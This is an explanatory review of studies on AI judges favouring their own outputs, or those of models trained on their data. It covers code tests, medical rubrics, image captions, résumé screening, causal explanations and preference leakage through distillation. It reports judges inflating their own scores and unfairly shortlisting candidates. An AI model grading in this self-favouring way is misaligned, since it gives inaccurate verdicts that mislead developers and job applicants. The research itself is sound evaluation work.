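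The researchers also took the majority verdict of a panel of five judges, one from each family. On GPT-5's outputs, this reduced the ratio from 20 to 4.2. The panel could pass a failed test only if at least three judges did, and at least two of those had to be unrelated to GPT-5. Self-preference alone could not produce those verdicts, so part of the remaining ratio is probably due to GPT-5's mistakes being harder to see. Some self-preference may also remain, because GPT-5's own vote still counted towards the three.

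The panel's members also shared some errors. On tests that all 12 generators had failed, any "pass" verdict was wrong. The five judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 on these tests, where 0 is chance agreement, so they tended to pass the same failures. On IFEval, the panel did not significantly reduce the ratio for any of its members.

GPT-5 was also lenient towards its relative GPT-oss 120B. One of the paper's figures implies that GPT-5 passed 22% of that model's failures on LiveCodeBench, while another implies about 7%. The size of the family effect is therefore uncertain, but both rates are well above the 1.9% for unrelated models.

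### Pairwise comparison was the worst format

Pombal and colleagues also had judges grade the IFEval answers in four ways: one criterion at a time, all criteria at once, with a single overall score, and by pairwise comparison. The judges saw the same criteria each time. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than in the other formats, and rubrics did not reduce it relative to overall scores. Grading one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than grading them all together.

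The researchers suggest that a judge can more easily recognise and favour its own answer when it is shown next to a rival's. To save money, they compared the formats only with open models, so the gap between formats may be different for the strongest commercial judges.

The errors also tended to be less serious with rubrics. When a judge graded individual criteria and overrated its own answer relative to another model's, it turned a deserved loss into a tie in at least 88% of cases and into a win in the rest. In a pairwise comparison, a judge can avoid ties and pick its own answer as the winner.

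### Medical rubrics without an answer key

The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,600 criteria written by people. Some of the criteria are matters of opinion, such as whether the tone is right, and no program can check them. Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models, one from each family, as the reference.

The researchers measured how much each judge's score for a generator differed from the reference score, after subtracting the judge's average leniency towards all 12 generators. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. Leading models' scores often differ by less than that.

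The 10.9 points may not all be self-preference. Six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B's answers, by 3 to 5 points, so the answers may have had faults that weaker judges tend to miss. GPT-5's bonus is harder to explain this way, because no other judge overrated its answers by more than 1.9 points and most underrated them.

Some judges graded their own failures more harshly than those of unrelated models. The ratio was 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers compared each judge only with generators of similar quality, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose to 1.13, while the ratios for the two Llama models stayed well below 1.

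A judge can be stricter on its own failures and still inflate its own score. Scout raised its own score by 2.6 points despite its low ratio, because it had failed more criteria than most generators. Even at a lower rate of wrong passes, it received about 6,300 of them, compared with about 5,500 for the average unrelated model.

The weakness of the HealthBench results is that the reference is a vote of AI judges. If GPT-5 was right about a criterion and the voters were wrong, the method counts GPT-5's verdict as an error. Qwen3 235B matched the vote on 94% of criteria, partly because its own vote counted towards the result, while GPT-5, which had no vote, matched it on 86%. On LiveCodeBench, where a program supplied the reference, GPT-5 was right 97% of the time and Qwen3 235B only 65%, though grading code is a very different task.

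The vote can also hide self-preference, because a voter's bias becomes part of the reference. GPT-oss 120B's ratio was 1.00 against the full vote, but rose to 1.26 when the researchers removed its model family from the vote. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The other judges' ratios barely changed.

### Image captions

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preference in models that handle images as well as text. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human captions as a reference and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

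Some judges give higher scores than others, and some models write better captions. To remove both differences, the researchers first rescaled each judge's average scores so that all judges had the same mean and spread. Then, for each generator, they measured how many standard deviations each judge's score was above or below the average of the 12 judges.

All 12 models rated their own captions above that average, with and without reference captions. If each model had an even chance of being above or below the average, all 12 would be above it about once in 4,000 tries. With references, the values ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL to 3.02 for InternVL2.5.

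These values do not measure how many points a model adds to its own score. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is about 3.3, which a judge reaches when the other 11 give identical scores and it gives a higher one. InternVL2.5 was therefore almost alone in scoring its own captions as high as it did, but the gap between its scores and the others' could still have been small.

The method removes the quality that judges agree on, but nobody collected human ratings of these captions, so it can't show which judge was right when they disagreed. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture, then gave the caption full marks, 24 points above its usual score. It may have favoured its own caption or misread the image the same way twice.

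The study also found some preference within model families. Four of the models are built on a Qwen language model, and 9 of the 12 values they gave one another were above average. If each value were equally likely to be above or below average, 9 or more would be above it about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence on its own. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models, which inherit parts of its design or training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, strongly favoured each other, so a mutual preference does not prove that two models are related.

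Koyama and colleagues then combined the scores of five judges into a weighted average. Without reference captions, the value for GPT-4o's captions was 1.08 when GPT-4o judged them and 0.23 when the combined judge did. For InternVL2.5, the value fell from 3.03 to 0.34. But an average of several judges will usually be close to the average judge, so it would do well on this measure even if all five judges were wrong.

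Agreement with human ratings is a better test of the combined judge, and combining made little difference to it. On one set of human-rated captions, Kendall's tau was 0.564 for the combined judge and 0.561 for GPT-4o alone. On another, it was 0.590 for the combined judge and 0.615 for GPT-4o alone.

### Job applications

Applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers use language models to choose whom to interview. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) asked whether applicants benefit from using the same model as the employer. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had nine models write a new opening summary for each. A judge then compared two summaries of the same candidate and picked the stronger.

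GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred their own summaries to the human ones. After the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and word choice, they estimated that GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%, a gap of 82 percentage points.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist. They drew five candidates and entered each one twice, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary written by the model acting as judge. The judge then picked four of the ten entries. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each of 24 occupations, using the same three models as judges. A judge with no preference would pick two entries of each kind on average.

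Across the occupations, candidates with summaries written by the judge were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantage in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If the 60% is a relative increase, these candidates took about 2.5 of the four places. But elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for a difference in percentage points, which would mean they took about 3.2.

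These figures do not show how much of the advantage is self-preference. The simulation included no summaries by other models, so a judge that liked all AI-written summaries equally would produce the same result. Żatuchin's re-analysis of product descriptions found that models preferred AI-written text in general, with hardly any extra preference for their own.

Models did not consistently prefer their own summaries to those of other models. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points, so an applicant screened by GPT-4o might have done better using DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own summaries, by 12 to 16 points after the adjustment for writing style. When the researchers used human judgements of quality instead, no model showed a significant preference for its own summaries. But each of those comparisons used only 30 pairs of summaries, and one estimate of 13 points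 had a margin of error of about 35 points either way, so they could easily have missed a real preference.

The AI-written summaries may also have been more informative. The models wrote them from the whole résumé, while the judge saw only the summaries. In one example, the human summary describes an outgoing person who wants to work in customer service. GPT-4-turbo's version adds a degree, two languages and high customer satisfaction ratings, so an employer could reasonably prefer it.

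Two further results suggest that the judges don't favour their own summaries only for the information in them. In one, the models reworded the human summaries, and most judges still favoured their own versions, though less strongly. In the other, people compared some of the pairs, and the three main judges tended to choose their own summary even when people thought the human one was better. A general preference for AI-written text could explain this second result equally well.

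Xu and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 to 61 points by telling it not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text. Adding two small Llama models and taking a majority vote brought it down to 30. Much of that second reduction may be noise, because the smaller Llama model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed no preference and its choices had almost no relation to any feature of the text that the researchers measured. If both extra voters had chosen at random, they would have outvoted GPT-4o a quarter of the time and cut the preference from 82 to 41 points without making the panel any better at recognising a good summary.

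## Why a model might favour its own text

Many of the judges in these experiments favoured their own texts without being told who had written them. A judge might do this because it recognises its own writing, finds the wording familiar, or accepts a mistake that it would make itself. Telling a judge who wrote a text may also affect the score. The cause matters because a developer can remove a label or rewrite a text, but neither step helps if the judge and the generator make the same mistake.

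### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small model Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 news articles that also had human summaries. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from the human ones but not from those of the other models.

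To test whether recognition affects preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 articles until they identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. The same happened on a second news dataset not used in the training.

The result shows that self-recognition and self-preference rise together, but not that one causes the other. The training taught a model to answer "1" or "2" according to which summary was its own. The model may have kept giving that answer when given a very similar prompt about which summary was better.

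As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to answer at random or always answer "1". These models' scores fell on the same line, which the researchers took as support for their explanation. That support is weak, because a model that always answers "1" scores 50% on both questions once the two orders are averaged, and a model that picks the longer summary whatever the question would see both scores shift by the same amount. The researchers call their evidence initial and say that control tasks cannot fully establish the cause.

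Causation could also run the other way, with models claiming a text as their own because they rate it highly. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* found strong signs of this in a test of 21 models. The models easily identified their own text when the alternative came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one. In pairwise comparisons, recognition and preference were closely related, with an R² of 0.61 to 0.89 depending on the task.

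Some of the recognition is probably real. After the researchers adjusted for the models' strength, 21 of 23 judges still did better than chance in pairwise comparisons. Training three small models to recognise their own text also raised their preference for it, by a median of 25 percentage points. This result repeats the 2024 finding with newer models, but the same objection about carried-over answers applies.

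Recognition is much weaker when a judge sees only one text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. With ten possible authors, a model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and most of the models did worse. When asked to name the author, they did little better than guessing. Judges that score answers one at a time therefore probably can't recognise their own well, though they may still favour them for other reasons.

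### Familiar wording

A judge could also favour text that it finds easy to predict. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive word:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives to the n words of the text, each based on the words before it. Suppose that at the end of a letter, a model gives "Kind" a probability of 0.2, and then "regards" a probability of 0.8. The perplexity of "Kind regards" is (0.2 × 0.8)^(−1/2), or 2.5, as if the model had been choosing between 2.5 equally likely words each time. If "Warm greetings" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2, its perplexity is 10. Models write by choosing words to which they give a high probability, so their own text usually has low perplexity for them.

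In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested whether models favour text that is more predictable to them. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. For six open models, they measured the perplexity of both answers, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model, and compared the models' choices with the human votes. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did.

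The researchers then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. For those judges, authorship seemed to make no difference once the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was.

If a judge favours its own text because that text has low perplexity for it, it should favour text from related models nearly as much. Models trained on much the same text assign similar probabilities to the same words, so a related model's answer will usually have low perplexity for the judge too. The judge should also favour predictable text from an unrelated model or a person.

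The evidence comes from weak models from 2023, several of which had little or no self-preference to explain. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference, but the researchers could not obtain the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. They found that newer Llama models also favoured low-perplexity text more than people do. But the conversations contained no answers by those models, so this finding shows a preference for predictable text without linking it to self-preference.

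Predictable answers may also differ from others in ways the comparison did not control for. For example, a long, repetitive list is easy to predict, and weak judges of that period often preferred padded lists. The apparent preference for familiar wording could partly be a preference for length.

Wataoka and colleagues' figure for GPT-4's self-preference is doubtful because some of the human votes behind it may be wrong. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons and its rival's in 278. GPT-4 agreed with them 94% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42% of the time when they preferred the rival's, and the difference, 0.52, was taken as GPT-4's bias. If voters picked the worse answer one time in ten, about 217 of the 278 votes for the rival would be mistakes, and the same calculation would give a bias of 0.78 for a judge that always picked the better answer.

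To study the role of familiarity, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, which should make the two write more alike. Their DBG scores, which compare a judge's verdicts on its own answers with those of a panel, fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. Familiarity would explain the fall, but the training may also have made both models better judges.

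### Making the same mistake

A judge that reasons its way to a wrong answer is likely to find that answer convincing regardless of its source. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

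Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. It lowered the scores of stronger models, because the judge marked some of their correct answers as wrong. The judges in this simulation never read text by the other models, so neither recognition nor familiar wording could have affected the scores.

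The size of the effect depends on how often the judge and the generator make the same mistake. If both get the same 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and choose the same wrong option on 60 of them, the judge adds 6 percentage points to the generator's score. Two related Llama models in the study chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which would add 9.7 points in this example. The extra 3.7 points would look like a preference for the judge's own model family.

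Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. Choosing a judge from a different company than the generator's would not have prevented these shared mistakes.

The simulation probably overstates the effect for judges that read explanations, since a good explanation may lead a judge to correct its own answer. Shared mistakes also can't explain all self-preference, because Roytburg and colleagues found that several large judges still preferred their own wrong answer to another model's answer with the same mistake.

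### Being told who wrote it

Chae and colleagues had ten judges rate sets of ready-made story elements, which let them separate the effect of an authorship label from the effects of style. Each model had made 30 sets, each time choosing 20 elements from a pool of 200. The sets still reflected each model's preferences, as a simple program that compared each set with the most similar others could identify the model behind it 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

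The judges scored each set for originality, coherence, how far the elements depended on one another and whether they made a story worth telling. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores, but the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for quality and left out two judges that barely distinguished between sets. The remaining eight judges rated their own sets slightly lower on originality than other models' sets.

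The researchers then matched each judge's own sets with other models' sets that it had scored almost equally. Labelling a set "your own selection" instead of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on average, whichever model had chosen it. The effect was largest on scores for how much the elements depended on one another (0.57 points) and smallest on scores for coherence (0.29).

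Six judges gave sets higher scores when they were labelled as the judge's own work, and lower scores when they were labelled as another model's, than when they had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for sets labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered sets labelled as another model's more. Part of the effect is therefore a penalty for other models' work. No set was labelled as written by a human, so it is unclear whether the judges mark down anyone else's work or only that of other language models.

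A second experiment used 90 research proposals written by the same ten models and rewritten by another model in a uniform style. The effect was smaller and less consistent. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. If the judges simply favoured anything labelled as theirs, the feasibility score should have risen too.

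In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) varied what a judge model was told about its own identity. In one task, a model saw a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and wrote one of two model names after each. On ChatGPT's public website, 90% to 98% of GPT-4o's choices favoured GPT over Claude or Gemini. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where no standard instruction tells the model its name, the figure was 51% to 53%, about what chance would produce. Adding one line that told GPT-4o it was ChatGPT raised it to over 90% again. When GPT-4o was told it was Claude or Gemini, it favoured that model almost every time.

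The effect on decisions was much smaller. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job candidate who had praised one model, or a product that ran on it. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models rated the candidate or product higher when it was linked to the model they had been told they were, often by less than a quarter of a point on a 7-point scale.

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a role, because telling them to be neutral hardly changed the results. This is a weak test, because a model may have learned from its training text that an assistant speaks well of itself, and a request for neutrality might not undo that. The experiments also did not ask any model to judge its own writing.

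Studies with labels on real answers have had mixed results. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences on one news dataset but showed no clear change on the other. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference.

The medical result may differ from that of Chae and colleagues because a judge can't necessarily identify an answer as its own from the model's name. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0. If the judges in the medical study also couldn't reliably identify themselves by name, labelling an answer "gpt-5.6-sol" would not have had the same effect as labelling it "your own". The medical study's judges are much newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though, and may identify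 themselves more reliably.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Someone paraphrases the judge's answer | Nobody tells the judge who the author is | A relative of the judge wrote the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Preference falls | Preference remains if the style is recognisable | Preference only if the judge mistakes the text for its own |
| Familiar wording | Preference falls if the new wording is less predictable | Preference remains | Preference for the relative too |
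| Shared mistakes | Preference remains | Preference remains | Preference where the relative made the same mistake |
| Authorship labels | Preference remains if the label does | No preference | Depends only on the label |

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested the predictions about paraphrasing. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave a short reason for each choice. When the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the right answer more often. Kimi K2, for example, chose the right answer 32% of the time, up from 29%. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers.

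This fits self-recognition, but it fits familiarity equally well, because replacing a word the model chose with one it didn't will usually raise the perplexity. The results for one judge, Mistral Small, are hard to reconcile with self-recognition. It identified its own answers only 8% of the time, yet it preferred its own wrong answer to a right one in 73% of cases. The synonyms reduced its recognition by 1 point and its wrong choices by nearly 7.

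Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected a larger drop in self-preference, but the judges instead chose their own wrong answers more often. Neither recognition nor familiar wording predicts this increase. With both answers in the same style, the judge may have picked the conclusion it agreed with, as the shared-mistakes explanation suggests. That would explain why the preference remained, but less easily why it grew. The judge may also have weakened its rival's argument while rewriting it.

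Style still mattered to some judges. When the researchers paired the rival's correct answer with an explanation in the judge's own style, and the judge's wrong answer with the rival's explanation, the three larger models became more likely to choose the correct answer and the two smaller ones less likely. Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the basic experiment with three judges and compared how each treated its own mistakes and other models' mistakes. Only the largest, Llama 4 Scout, still favoured its own, by 6.5 points.

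Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. This lowered the DBG score from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. But having a single strong model rewrite both answers may also make them more equal in quality, which would lower the DBG score even for a judge that was only guessing. The drop therefore isn't clear evidence that style caused the preference.

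The medical judges favoured their own answers even when names were hidden, so labels can't be the only cause of self-preference. Chae and colleagues argue that their unlabelled test also counts against familiarity as a cause, because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. However, they did not measure perplexity, and choosing from fixed sentences may not make a shuffled list of those choices easier for the model to predict.

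The best way to tell self-recognition apart from the other explanations is to look at how judges treat related models. GPT-5 was lenient towards GPT-oss 120B as well as itself, and *Who Judges Matters* cites a 2025 study in which judges favoured models that behave like them. Familiar wording and shared mistakes both predict this, but self-recognition predicts it only if a judge mistakes related models' text for its own. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare the judge's answers with other models' answers that are equally predictable and reach the same conclusion. Wataoka and colleagues matched answers on predictability, and Roytburg and colleagues matched them on the mistake, but neither study did both.

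## Judging models that learned from the judge's data

A judge can favour familiar wording, or accept mistakes it would make itself, even when another model wrote the text. Both are especially likely if that model learned from the judge. This often happens through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model, the student, to imitate a strong model's answers to thousands of prompts. If the strong model, called the teacher, then grades the student, a high score may partly reflect how closely the student copied it. In the tax assistant example, this happens when M writes the training data and later grades the resulting model.

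Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Preference Leakage*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Preference leakage occurs when a judge scores a model higher than an equally capable but unrelated judge would, because the model was trained on data written by the judge or a related model. New test questions don't help, because the trained model has learned a way of answering rather than particular answers.

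*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes self-preference as a bias of the judge and leakage as a flaw in the set-up. A judge that inflates the score of a model trained on its data may still be suitable for comparing two models unconnected to it.

### How a teacher and a judge can be related

Li and colleagues distinguish three relationships between the teacher and the judge. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, either because it is a fine-tuned version of the other or because it was trained on the other's outputs. Or they can belong to the same model family, like two versions of GPT.

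A developer can train a model on a competitor's outputs, so choosing a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee that the judge is unrelated to the model's teacher.

### Six students of three teachers

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were both the teachers and the judges. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. The researchers then trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B separately on each teacher's answers, producing three students from each model. They started from versions not yet trained as assistants, because that training might have included answers from other models.

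The students answered 500 difficult questions from Arena-Hard and 805 requests from AlpacaEval 2.0, and the teachers compared the answers in pairs. The two students in each pair had the same base model and prompts, so any consistent difference between them came from their teachers' answers.

The preference leakage score compares how two judges, i and j, treat their own students:

score = ½ × [(w_ii − m_i) / m_i + (w_jj − m_j) / m_j]

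Here w_ii is the win rate that judge i gives its own student, and m_i is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The terms for j are defined the same way. Suppose judge i gives its own student a win rate of 60% and judge j gives that student 45%. The average is 52.5%, so judge i's rate is 7.5 points, or 14.3%, above the average. Judge j gives its own student 55% and judge i gives that student 40%. The average is 47.5%, so judge j's rate is 7.5 points, or 15.8%, above the average. The score is the mean of 14.3% and 15.8%, about 15%.

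When there are no ties and the students are evenly matched, the score is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student, here 60 − 45 = 15 points. The score is larger than the gap when one student is much better. If the judges gave student i win rates of 87.5% and 72.5%, the gap would still be 15 points but the score would be 23%.

### Large scores and scores near zero

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge. The table shows each pair's average score over the two benchmarks.

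| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

When the score is this large, the choice of judge can determine which student wins. In an AlpacaEval comparison with a score of 18.4%, GPT-4o's Mistral student had a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% when Gemini was.

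The exact figures depend on the judging prompt. When the researchers reworded it, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval, but remained clearly positive on both. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 stayed between −1.5% and 4.5%.

A high score shows that each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but not which judge is wrong. In the worked example, if people preferred student i 45% of the time, judge j would match them exactly and all the bias would be judge i's. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini 1.5 showed the strongest bias towards its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama 3.3. With 100 questions, a win rate can easily be off by 10 points, so the order is tentative.

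The scores near zero are harder to interpret. The reassuring explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had little bias and most of the leakage in the experiment was Gemini's, but the size of the leakage must depend on the pair of judges as well as on each judge. If each judge added a fixed bonus to its own student's score, bonuses of about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama would fit the first three judges' results with Mistral and match the order in the human comparison. No fixed bonus fits Claude's results, because it would have to be about 7 points when Claude is paired with GPT-4o and −8 when it is paired with Gemini.

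The other explanation is that some judges have similar preferences. Suppose people like the students of GPT-4o and Llama equally, but both judges prefer the layout of the Llama student's answers and give that student a 60% win rate. The score would be zero, even though both judges overrate the Llama student by 10 points. A developer who replaces GPT-4o with Llama as the judge and sees no change therefore can't tell whether there was no leakage or the two judges share a preference.

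### Second-generation students and older relatives

Li and colleagues tested whether leakage passes through a second generation of models. Mistral students that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote training data for new Mistral students, which GPT-4o and Gemini then judged. The leakage score was 19.3% when the second generation used the same prompts as the first and 22.3% when it used different ones, compared with 23.6% for students trained directly on the judges' data. The extra step removed little of the leakage. A model can inherit a judge's preferences through its teacher, even if its developer never used the judge.

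Leakage was weaker when the judge was only a relative of the teacher. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro did. The researchers attribute the lower score to bigger differences in architecture and training data. But the older models were also weaker judges, which could lower the score too, because a judge that guesses gives every student a win rate of about 50% and so produces a score near zero, even if it is related to the teacher.

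### What makes leakage stronger or weaker

Smaller students had somewhat higher scores. Among Qwen3 students, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 31.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 25.6% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur in every answer, such as format, but they did not test this. The decline is modest and uneven, and the largest student had only 14 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about students the size of leading models.

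The researchers replaced part of the 30,000 answers with answers written by people or other models, leaving between 10% and 70% from the original teacher. The leakage score rose with the teacher's share, and there was no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

Leakage also varied with the type of question, with maths problems producing the least and writing and programming producing more. A judge's preferences have less room to affect its verdict when a question has one right answer. Programs can also be right or wrong, but a judge that reads the code without running it may be influenced by its style.

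The training method made the largest difference. Students trained to imitate the teacher's answers scored 23.6%. Students that learned first from human-written answers and then from the teacher's choices between two answers scored 5.2%. The second step used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. Students that received no training, only four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, scored −2.7%. A teacher that supplies labels thus seems to pass on less of its style than one that supplies text, though the DPO students had only one round of training on a fixed set of preferences.

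### What the student picks up

The judges were poor at identifying their own students. Shown one answer, they correctly classified whether their student had written it 41% to 53% of the time. Shown two, they picked their student's answer 30% to 52% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% in both tests. But a small text classifier that Li and colleagues trained on the answers identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students' answers clearly differed in ways that could affect the judges' decisions without the judges identifying the student, so self-recognition is an unlikely cause of the leakage.

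To find out which features mattered, the researchers had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, format or wording while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama 3.3 and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Without distinctive style | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Without distinctive format | 9.8% | 14.5% |
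| Without distinctive wording | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Style and format account for part of the leakage, but at least half of it remained after each rewrite. Some of the rest may come from content, such as which points an answer includes or which mistakes it makes. Some may also come from the features that each rewrite left in place, since the researchers removed only one feature at a time.

### Leaderboards and attempts at correction

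AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench have all used GPT-4 to judge models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, whose training data came from GPT models. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of LMArena, where people vote. Three sizes of Vicuna ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 ranked one place higher. This is weak evidence of leakage, because the Vicuna models rose only four places in total in a ranking of 41 models, and many other differences between the two leaderboards could have caused the shift.

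The researchers also tried to correct GPT-4's verdicts on answers that people had already compared. They measured its error bias, which is how much more often it wrongly chose the answer it was expected to favour than wrongly chose the other. The bias was 17.8 points at first. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial and paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce it (18.3 and 18.7 points), while asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. The only large improvement, to 7.3, came from adjusting the verdicts by the bias GPT-4 had shown on similar cases set aside for the purpose.

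This experiment may not have measured leakage at all. The appendix describes each pair as one answer by GPT-4 and one by its student. If so, a preference for GPT-4's answer would be self-preference, and leakage would favour the student and so reduce the measured bias.

### When the teacher is unknown

Researchers can avoid a related judge only if they know what the model learned from, and developers often don't disclose this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. A researcher might choose Claude to judge a DeepSeek model because the two come from different companies, but if the accusation is right, that model could have learned from Claude's outputs.

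Such links may be common. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents from November 2026. The review found Chinese companies and universities using OpenAI models and other American tools to build training data for Qwen and other systems. According to the article, distillation is legal and widespread in other countries too. Because preferences can pass through an intermediate student, even a developer that names its teacher model may not know which models' outputs were used to train that teacher.

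Some developers disclose which AI model labelled their preference data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model, names Qwen3-235B as the labeller that scored about 6.2 million answers for the model's preference data. Anyone who evaluates Apertus can therefore avoid using Qwen models as judges.

Without such records, researchers can still look for signs of a connection in the models' mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often each pair of 18 models failed the same question than its difficulty would predict. For example, if two models each fail 5% of easy questions independently, they should both fail only 0.25% of them. Models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, shared more failures than expected.

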